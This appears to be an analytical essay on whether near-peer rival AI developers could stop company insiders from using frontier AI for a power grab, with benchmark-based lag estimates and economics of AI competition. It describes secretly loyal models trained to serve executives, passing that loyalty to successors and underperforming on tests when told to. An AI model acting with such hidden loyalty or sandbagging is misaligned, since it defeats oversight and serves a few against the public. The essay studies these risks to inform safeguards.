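# Rival AI developers as a check on a power grab by one company's insiders

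## The argument and what it is meant to prevent

A frontier developer is a company whose best AI models are at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Only a handful of companies qualify, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some researchers worry that insiders at such a company could one day use its models, computing power or training runs for a power grab. Insiders are executives or staff who can direct these resources, and a power grab is an illegitimate seizure of control over a state, or of power that no institution can any longer restrain. No one is known to have tried this. The researchers are concerned about who would command AI systems that outdo top human experts at weapons design, hacking, persuasion and political strategy.

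A common reply is that no developer leads by much. Rivals trail the leader by months, and so do some open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can run because their developers publish the trained parameters. If insiders at one company tried to seize power, other people could use AI that is nearly as good to stop them.

"Nearly as good" can refer to a short lead or a small capability gap. The lead is the calendar time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. The capability gap is the difference between what the two developers' systems can do at the same moment. A three-month lead means a small gap when progress is slow, but could mean a very large one when progress is fast. A near-peer rival is a developer whose models trail the leader's by months, not years.

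### How insiders could seize power

A small part of an army can carry out an ordinary military coup. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 interview by Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, the researcher Tom Davidson explains how, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side without shooting at each other, so plotters succeed by making everyone expect them to succeed. They take the radio station, announce victory convincingly, and rely on the lack of open resistance to confirm it. A tenth of an army can succeed this way if the other nine tenths don't know that their comrades also object, but plotters in a mature democracy usually can't recruit even a tenth.

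Advanced AI could change that, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), the report discussed in Filan's interview. The report names three risk factors.

One danger is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. AI systems that replaced these people and obeyed one person would remove that obstacle. The danger is greatest in the armed forces, where a head of state could openly demand such obedience as commander-in-chief. A chief executive could similarly replace a company's researchers with AI systems that obey only its top leadership.

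Another threat is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group that is deliberately trained into a model. In the report's scenario, an executive tells the company's AI workforce to make the next model secretly loyal. That model helps build its successor and passes the loyalty on, and eventually a later model designs or runs military systems. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought this would be very hard to do unnoticed, because this kind of training took a lot of human technical work. If AI research were automated, most of the people who might notice would no longer be involved.

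Company insiders probably need to keep the model's loyalty secret, whereas a president may not. In the interview, Davidson counts this against the company route, because someone might run a new test on a stored copy of the model five years later and find the loyalty. He also doubts that keeping hidden control over a real military would be easy, and it may be impossible, because hundreds of different AI systems would run hundreds of kinds of equipment, and contractors and security staff would check the designs.

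The remaining risk factor, and the most important one for the argument about rivals, is exclusive access, where a few people can use capabilities far stronger than anyone else's. This can happen across the industry if rising costs, accelerating progress or a government takeover leave only one or two frontier developers. It can also happen inside a company. Developers already use models internally before releasing them, or without releasing them at all, a practice called internal deployment. As models become more dangerous, developers have good safety reasons to keep the strongest ones from the public and even from most employees, but a chief executive may be able to insist on unrestricted use.

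The report uses an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will command about 10²³ computing operations per second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the company would have the equivalent of a million to ten billion workers, available day and night. Both figures are rough and the efficiency is an assumption, so the result could be well off. With that workforce, insiders might hack into the military's autonomous weapons, design and build their own, or get much better political advice than their opponents. They could also use it to plant secret loyalties too subtle for anyone else to find, which is how exclusive access makes the other two risk factors worse.

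### "Why don't other people use the powerful AI to stop you?"

Filan asks Davidson this question in the interview, and calls it a natural one whenever someone predicts that powerful AI will let people do harm. The skeptical argument based on it is stronger than it may look, partly because the people who worry most about AI-enabled coups accept much of it. Davidson and colleagues write that if everyone had the relevant capabilities, a small group would still struggle to take over a country, as "different actors could keep each other in check".

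An auditor whose AI is much weaker than the audited company's will find it hard to detect a secret loyalty in that company's systems. A rival with nearly equal AI doesn't have that disadvantage. It has also trained its own models with its own methods, so there is little reason to expect both companies' systems to be secretly loyal to the same people. Davidson thinks that even two separate companies would bring much of the benefit. Their systems could audit each other, and an army could let one company's AI steer a robot while giving the other's the power to shut it down. Hacking also looks less promising when defenders can use a comparable model to search their own software for vulnerabilities. Weapons from a secret programme would have to beat any countermeasures that other people's AI could design.

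The arms industry offers a loose precedent. Filan asks whether arms manufacturers, who own a lot of fighter planes, have ever staged a coup, and Davidson knows of no case. He attributes this to the need for soldiers, whom the state trains, and to the existence of several suppliers, who would all have to collude. The second reason is the same as the argument about rival AI developers. The precedent isn't strong evidence, since the need for soldiers might explain the absence of coups by itself, and Davidson expects AI to weaken both obstacles.

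The argument also depends very little on rival developers being virtuous. A company that would lose everything if a competitor staged a coup has a selfish reason to resist it, whatever its leaders think of democracy.

Davidson replies to Filan that each risk factor contains an asymmetry, and that better AI in other hands corrects only some of them. With exclusive access, the asymmetry is that other people's AI is worse, and close rivals would fix that. With loyal AI systems, the asymmetry is in who decided how the machines already in place behave. If the government's robots run software that obeys one man, a rival with an equally good model cannot load it onto those robots. The rival's AI can analyse and recommend, but it has no formal authority to act. Davidson is talking about a head of state, but the same difficulty would face anyone trying to stop company insiders whose secretly loyal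 models already ran inside ministries or the armed forces. A rival's audit would be useful before those systems go into service, so it should happen then.

Davidson and colleagues argue that the risk is significantly higher if only one project works at the frontier, but still serious if several similarly capable companies do. A lone project would leave no outsider with the expertise to audit it, and would make the government and the military dependent on a single supplier. Having several projects eases both problems but does not reduce the concentration of power inside each company. Rivals could also look close on every public measure but be far behind. When the report came out, no law required developers to disclose what their internal models could do, and a secretly loyal model could underperform on tests if the person it served told it to.

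### Where the argument comes from

The idea that many AIs would restrain each other is at least as old as OpenAI. Fortune (2015) reported OpenAI's launch in December 2015, calling it a research project started by entrepreneurs and scientists including Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman. Musk and his co-chair, Sam Altman, explained the plan in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which is quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, a reposted essay critical of the plan. Musk said that "we want AI to be widespread". Altman reasoned that a great many AIs would be more likely to stop the occasional bad actor. If a single AI were vastly more powerful than everything else and the wrong person got hold of it, he said, nothing could counteract it.

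The essay answers with a parable about atomic weapons. Elites worry that one country will monopolise the bomb, so they post instructions for a cheap homemade one to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are in ruins. This is a good objection where attack is much easier than defence. It has less force against a handful of large companies watching each other, because that arrangement gives the technology to far fewer parties than the parable does.

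Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a related case in a July 2024 essay defending open-weight models. He argued that publishing models keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, and that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more computing power can check bad actors with less. The second argument applies less well to a power grab by a leading developer's insiders, because the bad actors would be the ones with more computing power.

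In the more recent defence, *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), the computer scientist Andy Konwinski objects to a few private companies deciding who may work at the frontier, and proposes a well-funded research commons open to scientists from many institutions. He doesn't discuss coups. He concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest companies, so it might produce many competent critics and auditors but no near-peer rival.

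Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, is one of the doubters. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he ranks the actors who might misuse AI to seize power, and puts AI companies after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with competitive AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He writes that companies mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. He thinks ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent things like fraud, is unlikely to be able to restrain them.

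Amodei accepts the premise of the argument about rivals, at least for states. He says defences against AI-made drones, cyberattacks and propaganda will work only with comparably powerful AI behind them, so defence depends on a balance of power. He gives two reasons why such a balance might not protect people. Each generation of AI can help to build the next, which could give the leader a runaway advantage. And even if several powers do balance each other, each could still repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI of its own.

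### Four conditions

For rivals to stop a power grab that is already under way, at least one of them has to get through four steps:

1. It stays close to the leader in capability while the attempt is going on.
2. It notices what is happening in time to matter.
3. It is able to counter the attempt, with whatever computing power, access and legal authority that takes.
4. It chooses to.

People who find the argument reassuring usually have the first step in mind, which is the easiest to check from outside. But the check works only if all four steps hold. If each is 80% likely given that the earlier ones have held, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 90% each, it is 66%. To reach 80% overall, each step would need to be nearly 95% likely. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the 80% figure only illustrates how a check can fail more often than it works even when each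 step is likely to hold.

Having several rivals helps because only one needs to succeed. If three rivals each had a 41% chance and failed for unrelated reasons, there would be a 79% chance that at least one succeeded. But their reasons for failing would often be related. All three would fall short if the leader's progress suddenly accelerated or its secrecy held, so the true chance that at least one succeeds falls towards 41%.

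It would be a mistake to read the other 59% as the probability of a successful power grab. Insiders would first have to try, and the thing would have to work, so their plan is a chain too. When Filan presses Davidson for a number, he gives 10% for an AI-enabled coup in the United States, by a president or a company, and calls it "very made up". Behind it are roughly two uncertain steps at 40% each: that somebody powerful decides to do something egregious, and that it comes off technically. (That makes 16%, and he says as he talks that his figure should maybe be higher.)

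### Defeating an attempt and deterring one

Those four steps describe how rivals could defeat an attempt. Rivals might also deter one, if insiders expect to fail and so never start. Deterrence requires less, because a rival that would not have noticed the attempt can still deter it if the insiders believe the rival would notice.

Even an unreliable check may deter insiders. If they put the chance of rivals stopping them at 41%, an attempt would leave them worse off on average if failure would hurt them more than about 1.4 times as much as success would help them (0.59 divided by 0.41). Executives who are already rich and free have a lot to lose. Filan similarly argues that heads of AI companies seem to have comfortable lives, so even a one-in-twenty chance of disaster ought to put them off, though the danger Filan has in mind is a secretly loyal AI turning on its master. Davidson and colleagues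 suggest that leaders might contemplate seizing power only if a clear opportunity arises. They say this about safeguards in general, but it should apply to close rivals, who make the opportunity less clear.

Deterrence depends on the insiders' own estimate of their chance of failure, though, and they know things their rivals don't, such as how good the unreleased models are. If that knowledge lowers their estimate from 41% to 10%, the loss from failure must be more than nine times the gain from success before the attempt is a bad bet. Someone who thinks taking over the world is worth almost any risk won't be deterred by a 10% or a 41% chance of failure.

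Deterrence also works only if the person makes a deliberate decision about whether to seize power, and they may never make one. In the most plausible scenarios, according to Davidson and colleagues, the person starts out wanting much more moderate amounts of power. An executive who takes a bit more control each month, each time for a respectable business reason, may never weigh the odds of a coup.

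## How far behind the leader its rivals are

Public estimates of how far apart AI developers are mostly come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for testing models. Benchmarks give differences in score, so an estimate that a rival is "three months behind" requires converting a score difference into time.

One way to measure a follower's lag is to find when a leading model first matched the follower's newest score. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) writes this as D − T, where D is the follower's release date and T is the first date any proprietary model reached the same score. The other way is to divide the difference in score by the number of points the best models gain in a year.

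Either method needs a scale that stays useful for years, which no single benchmark does, because models soon get nearly everything right. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model's expected score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as its general capability rises, and Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of all the models together. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, giving 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, another research organisation. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model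 has a 50% chance of completing.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on the index and Anthropic's best model scored 165. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI brought out the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The difference between the two companies is then:

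2 points ÷ 14 points a year ≈ 0.14 years, or about seven weeks.

Epoch AI has also measured a gain of about 15 points a year since April 2024, which shortens the estimated lag by only half a week. But models without reasoning gained 6 points a year, and at that rate a two-point gap would mean a lag of four months.

The scores are the less reliable part of this calculation. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, or about three points (eleven weeks) either way. If the September models have intervals this wide, a two-point gap is too small to show which is better, and it's safer to call the companies level than to say that one leads by seven weeks.

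Epoch also refits the whole index when new results come in, which can change old scores. In October 2025, Epoch compared a seven-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and o3, an OpenAI model released four months before GPT-5. In the September 2026 table, those two models are three points apart. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, has since put the top score at 174, but it puts GPT-4 at 122, compared with 126 in Epoch's September table. Subtracting 167 from 174 therefore wouldn't reliably measure progress since September. Some of the rise is probably real, since Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of test results, lists a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

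### How long anyone stays in front

Both methods measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The follower will take that long to reach the leader's current level only if it improves as fast as the leader did.

The time a model spends at the top is better evidence on this, because it records how long someone actually took to overtake it. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 held the top score for roughly a year after March 2023, and that the next longest reign, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after GPT-4 lost it in February 2024, a count that runs to June 2026. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. (It's a coincidence that Astra's margin over Anthropic's model also comes to seven weeks.)

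In eight of the seventeen changes of top model, OpenAI replaced its own model. By the scores in Epoch's September table, the lead passed from one company to another nine times. OpenAI held it for about four fifths of the period, including three spells of roughly six to seven months. A company can stay in the lead much longer than any one of its models, which may last only weeks at the top.

But rivals may have been less than half a year behind during those spells. On 5 February 2026, two months into the latest one, OpenAI released a model that scored 156.2 and Anthropic released one that scored 155.0. At 14 points a year, that 1.2-point gap put Anthropic about a month behind.

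### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Most other developers are further back. The table below uses Epoch AI's scores for models released up to 13 August 2026, before Astra was released. Claude Fable 5 then had the top score, 162.5, and OpenAI was less than a point behind. Both lag columns are calculated from those scores and release dates.

| Developer | Best model and release date | Score | Months behind, by dividing | Months behind, by matching dates |
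|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3, 16 July | 157.3 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 13 August | 157.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max, 2 August | 156.4 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6, 12 August | 156.2 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4 Pro 0813, 13 August | 155.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2, 5 August | 155.2 | 6.3 | 5.9 |

Judging only by released models, insiders at OpenAI or Anthropic would have one rival about level with them and at least six more no more than roughly half a year behind.

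The decimals in these lags are unreliable because a small difference in score can change a lag by almost a month. Grok 4.6 scored 156.15, and an OpenAI model had reached 156.22 in February, which puts xAI 6.2 months behind. If Grok had scored a tenth of a point higher, it would have been matched with a model from March, and the lag would have been 5.3 months. Google's entry comes from its Flash line of faster, cheaper models, so it may understate what Google can build.

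The two methods also give different results when the leader jumps ahead. Astra raised the top score by about four and a half points, if the September figures are comparable with the earlier ones. Dividing the score gap by the yearly rate adds nearly four months to the lag of every developer that released nothing new. Their date-matched lags stay the same, because the date when a leader first passed each developer's score hasn't changed. Someone who quotes only date-matched lags can therefore miss a sudden widening of the capability gap.

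Chinese developers used to be further behind. According to Epoch AI, every model to hold the top score since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Kimi K3's gap is close to the four-month minimum.

### Models that anyone can download

Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis found that open-weight models trailed the best models by three months on average. Epoch AI put the average at four months for the period since January 2026. The scores fluctuate enough that the extra month is weak evidence that the gap has grown.

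The same analysis gives an average gap of eight points, which at 14 points a year is almost seven months, rather than the four months found by matching dates. The estimates probably differ partly because the frontier advances in jumps, and a new leading model usually overshoots the score that a follower later reaches. Matching dates measures the lag from the day of that model's release, whereas dividing by the yearly rate assumes that the leader improved gradually and passed the follower's score some time before the release. Neither method is wrong, but "four months" and "eight points" give quite different impressions. If the old relation to METR's time horizon still held, an eight-point lead would mean that the leader could complete tasks about three times as long as the follower could.

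AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, earlier cited outside data that put the general gap at four to eight months. It has since run its own tests of hacking ability, which matters more for a power grab than most abilities that general benchmarks measure. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. GLM-5.2, which the company Z.ai released in June 2026, was the best open-weight model at hacking that AISI had tested.

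AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from problems for technically minded beginners to ones for experts with ten years' experience. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the leading closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

The harder test was a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps in sequence, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as a closed model released almost seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't at the frontier when it came out. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it had few such networks and couldn't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long task.

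AISI concludes from these tests that open-weight models trail by four to seven months on hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It warns against drawing inferences about any other capability. It also doesn't claim that the gap will keep narrowing, since in April 2026 two closed models made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave another reason for caution in October 2026, when it listed a lag of six to seven months on Epoch's separate index of hacking ability. The best open-weight model on that index was GLM-5.2's successor. Epoch's index is a different measure from AISI's, so its figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

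Even for one model, the lag depends heavily on the test. Using date matching, yaroslavvb calculated that GLM-5.2 is 3.4 months behind on the index kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. The same method gives almost seven months on Epoch's index, and AISI's two results fall between those figures.

### What a lag in months can miss

An overall score averages many capabilities, but insiders might need only one, such as breaking into military networks, at a level that nobody else could defend against. Kimi K3, for example, was about five points below the top of Epoch's index in July, closer than Google's best model at the time. But it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on finding and exploiting software flaws, The Decoder reported. CAISI had also judged GLM-5.2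 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models.

Epoch points out that a highly specialised model can get a low overall score and still be very good in its own field, so a rival might also be a better defender than its ranking suggests. But Epoch suspects that the index overstates the abilities of open-weight models, because there is some evidence that their developers train harder for the benchmarks.

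Saturated tests also obscure gaps between models, because a large difference in ability produces almost no difference in score near the top of a benchmark's range. Astra scored 99.9% on one version of ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, so even a far better successor could gain at most 0.1 percentage points. OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, leaves more room for improvement. OpenAI reports scores of 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for its predecessor. An index can keep separating the best models if it includes enough tests like this.

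The software around a model, often called a harness, can change a benchmark result more than the model does. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard harness. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with an adapter that let it keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next (Buntz 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Measuring a lead with the standard harness makes the comparison between models fairer, but insiders and a rival trying to stop them would both use whichever harness worked best.

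Even the choice of tests within an index can change the companies' ranking. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted Artificial Analysis's results on 3 September. Astra was five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, level with OpenAI's previous model, and behind Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3. Six days later, after revising the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported Astra tied with Fable 5.1 and six points above OpenAI's previous model. Meta's position in the first results is also hard to reconcile with Epoch's index, on which its August model had a six-month lag. The new model may have been a big improvement, but the two indices also measure different things.

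Published scores also leave out models that developers haven't released, or that nobody has tested on enough benchmarks. In Epoch's September table, Anthropic was five months behind OpenAI at the end of April 2026. But the table omits Anthropic's Mythos Preview, one of the two models behind the April jump in hacking ability, so the index made Anthropic look much weaker than it was. It could also understate the strength of a leader that keeps its best model inside the company.

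### Equal models, unequal computing power

Two developers with equally good models can still be very unequal, because computing power limits how many copies each can run and how long each copy can work on a problem. If one company could run a million AI workers and its rival had a tenth of the chips, the rival could run only about 100,000 of the same quality to search its own software for flaws, audit suspicious code or design countermeasures.

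Figures for how computing power is divided are much rougher than the scores. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American advantage over China in computing power at around tenfold and says that it translates into a lead of about seven months in models. If that's right, a modest-sounding lag can accompany a very large difference in the number of AI systems each side could put to work. But the ratio doesn't show how the American total is split between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which would matter most if insiders at one of them tried to seize power.

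A rival with fewer chips can make up some of the difference if its model is cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated an average cost of $12.50 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. These figures are based on advertised prices, which include profit margins and discounts, so the difference in computing used may be much smaller than 45-fold. The lower cost also doesn't help with tasks that only the more expensive model can do.

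Each company's total computing power is hard to estimate, partly because developers don't publish full counts of the chips they can use. Chip ownership is also a poor guide, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, including Google, a rival. A developer may not be able to count on its usual chips during a crisis.

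## Why followers have kept up, and what open-weight models add

Followers stay close partly because each level of capability gets cheaper to reach and partly because knowledge leaks out of the leading company. The leader couldn't stop all of this if it tried. It can make its model harder to copy, for example, but it can't stop a rival's researchers from finding better methods themselves.

### The falling cost of catching up

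As developers find better training methods and data, they need less computing power to train a model to a given level of performance. Davidson and colleagues use an Epoch AI estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of three each year. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites Epoch researchers for a halving every eight months, which is nearly the same rate. In December 2025, Epoch's central estimate was a factor of six each year, though this was very uncertain.

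At a threefold yearly fall, a follower four months behind needs this fraction of the computing power that the leader used:

1 ÷ 3^(4/12) ≈ 0.69, or 69%.

At sixfold it needs about 55%. The same formula gives the figures for longer lags:

| Months behind | Share needed if the requirement falls threefold a year | Share needed if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 55% |
| 6 | 58% | 41% |
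| 12 | 33% | 17% |
| 24 | 11% | 3% |

So a rival that waits two years can match a model with far less computing power than the leader used. But a rival that relied on efficiency alone to stay four months behind would still need more than half of the leader's computing power.

This suggests Goldstein and Salib go too far when they write that matching the world's best model six months later is cheap. At the halving rate they cite, it would still take 59% of the original computing power. Their clearest cost comparison covers a longer period. OpenAI reportedly spent over $100 million training GPT-4, released in March 2023, and in late 2024 DeepSeek reported training V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. That is a twentyfold fall in about 21 months, or 5.5-fold a year, which is closer to Epoch's higher estimate than its lower one.

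Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research into how to train such a model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's published figure leaves out research too, and that the next developer to build a model like V3 won't have to repeat DeepSeek's research. Their reply is stronger for a developer copying V3 than for one trying to match this year's best model, whose training methods may still be secret.

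A follower's budget also has to grow. Davidson and colleagues estimate that development costs at the frontier grow 2.5-fold a year, and a rival that wants to stay four months behind must raise its spending just as fast. Suppose a developer is level with the leader today and then keeps its training budget flat. After two years, the developer will be about 11 months behind if the requirement falls threefold a year, or about eight months behind if it falls sixfold.

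Accepting a slightly worse model saves much more. Capability rises slowly with computing power, and Goldstein and Salib say that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. If doubling takes a thousandfold increase, a developer with half the leader's computing power gets about 93% of the leader's performance, and one with a tenth gets 79%. A customer might barely notice the 7% gap, but it could matter more between attackers and defenders, where the better model may find a flaw that the other misses.

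### Published research, departing staff and stolen weights

Training gets cheaper only for developers who know the better methods, and many of them have learned those methods from competitors. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design underlying today's language models. OpenAI and Anthropic built on that design and overtook Google, even though, as Goldstein and Salib point out, Google had looked like the obvious future monopolist because it also had money and enormous data centres.

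According to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek published a technical report on V3 and released the weights and training methods of its reasoning model R1, but not the training data. Any follower can use such publications, even one with no connection to DeepSeek.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes openness about science and source code from openness about things like safety techniques and goals. It argues that the first kind could tighten the race around the time that advanced AI arrives, which would leave rivals closer to the leader. The same reasoning implies that a leader could lengthen its lead by publishing less. Old papers would still help followers reach the level that the old methods allow, but followers would have to rediscover anything newer or hire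 someone who knew it.

It is hard for an AI company to stop its researchers from joining or founding rivals. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and a researcher who changes employer brings knowledge of which experiments failed, something papers rarely report. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* treats the small pool of people who can build cutting-edge systems as a barrier to entry, because competition for them is so expensive. But because so few people have these skills, a single departure can bring a lot of know-how to a rival that can afford the salary.

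A company can limit what each employee could take to a competitor by dividing a project among small teams. Automating the research could limit this further. If AI systems did most of the work, few people would understand the latest methods well enough to reproduce them elsewhere, and the AI systems couldn't resign and join a competitor. Insiders would also find it easiest in that situation to train a secret loyalty into an AI system without being noticed.

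The fastest way to catch up is to steal the weights. A thief who copies them gets the finished model without paying to train it, and that model could be one the developer has never released. Davidson and colleagues mention theft as one reason the number of developers near the frontier might grow, since better models are more worth stealing.

Theft is an unreliable check, though. The thief could be a foreign state or a criminal group with no interest in protecting constitutional government, and would have good reason to hide the stolen model. If the original were secretly loyal to the company's chief executive, the copy would be too. Davidson and colleagues want developers to have information security strong enough to withstand even their own senior executives. That would also make theft harder, but this seems worth accepting to make secret loyalties harder to create.

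### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. They can also distil a competitor's model by sending it many prompts and training on the replies.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of doing this to its Claude models, in violation of its terms of service. The company says it counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

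Some of the prompts allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished response, which gives a follower worked examples to train on. Others allegedly asked it to grade responses against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Anthropic says distillers may also have a model write tens of thousands of new tasks for this kind of training.

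This weakens one advantage a leader might hope to keep. According to Goldstein and Salib, progress now depends mainly on building good problems and virtual environments for reinforcement learning, and much less on collecting human text. Those environments are private, but if a follower can get the leader's product to write and mark the exercises, it gains some of the value of that work with each release. This may happen quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

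Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation. Anthropic says the three developers' advances depend on it "in significant part", but doesn't estimate how good their models would have been without it. Anthropic also sells a competing product and supports export controls on chips, which look less effective if Chinese developers are keeping up without help. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much distillation helped, because a few thousand difficult examples might improve a model more than millions of easy ones.

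Anthropic's defenses against distillation include classifiers that flag suspicious prompts and tools that detect coordination between accounts. It has tightened verification for the educational, research and start-up accounts that distillers most often exploited, and it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. It is also working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful as training data without making them worse for ordinary customers.

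These measures make distillation harder, but they probably can't stop it while the model is on sale to the public. Anthropic describes resellers that replace each banned account with a new one, including a network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out five months after the accusations and was still about four and a half months behind the leader. That is weak evidence about how well the measures work, since Moonshot could have used data it collected earlier or made the progress through its own research.

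Keeping a model inside the company prevents distillation much better than any classifier. Rivals can't prompt an internal model, so distillation only helps them catch up with the best model on sale. If insiders were using a much stronger model internally, their rivals would be copying its predecessor.

Distillation may also make two companies' models more likely to share a secret loyalty. A model trained on millions of outputs from a competitor's model might pick up some of that model's hidden dispositions, so an auditor would want to know where a rival's training data came from before using its model as a second opinion.

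### Does frontier AI tend towards monopoly?

All of this could keep followers close for years and still leave very few companies able to pay for the frontier. Economists call an industry a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. In symbols, the cost C of supplying a quantity Q satisfies

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂),

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the amounts that two separate firms would supply. Railways are the usual example, because a second company would have to lay a second track to carry passengers whom the first could have carried for little extra.

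Training a model costs a great deal once, but each answer is cheap after that. Brookings' *Market concentration implications of foundation models* adds that one company can make several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies could, and that newcomers struggle to get talent, data and computing power.

Davidson and colleagues likewise think frontier AI has many features of a natural monopoly, citing a 2024 study by Jon Schmid and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. They cite a forecast that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and say that data centres could cost hundreds of billions. On the other side, they note that Epoch's records of the most expensive models include four groups between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty after that, and that profits may attract more entrants. But they judge these reasons weaker overall,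 and expect the number of frontier developers to fall.

Goldstein and Salib disagree, arguing that a fixed cost excludes competitors only if it is large compared with the market. Their essay uses rough figures of $1 billion to train a frontier model, $5 billion a year to run it for OpenAI's users, and $13 billion in yearly revenue. On those figures, $8 billion is left after running costs, enough for eight companies to split the market equally and each pay for its own training run.

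That calculation is generous to their side, because eight competitors would push prices down and a training run is only part of a frontier developer's spending. According to the essay, the leading companies are losing money, mostly because of research and growth. But the comparison shows that a billion-dollar training run isn't enough to create a monopoly in a market of that size.

They also argue that followers prevent any company from keeping a monopoly for long. If the cost of laying track had halved every eight months, a rival railway could have waited a few years and built one cheaply. They don't expect AI products to attract users simply because they already have many, as social networks do. Data from each additional user is worth less, and too much training on users' preferences can make a model sycophantic. Customers may also pay for several products because one writes better code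 and another has a more pleasant personality.

*Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 brief from the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, while prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80%. Eight developers now offer the best performance available at some price, up from two about three years earlier, and few models keep that position for more than several months. But a few companies control the chips and cloud services that all these developers need. In 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for the main type of AI chip, and three providers had 74% of the cloud market. The OECD expects such risks to competition to intensify.

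Most of these economists and lawyers worry about high prices and poor products. Followers six months behind can prevent both, since a customer who dislikes the leader's price can wait or buy something slightly worse. Whether those followers can stop a power grab depends on how much the leader can do in six months. An economist could reasonably call the market competitive even if only one company remained at the frontier, as long as dozens of slightly older models kept prices low.

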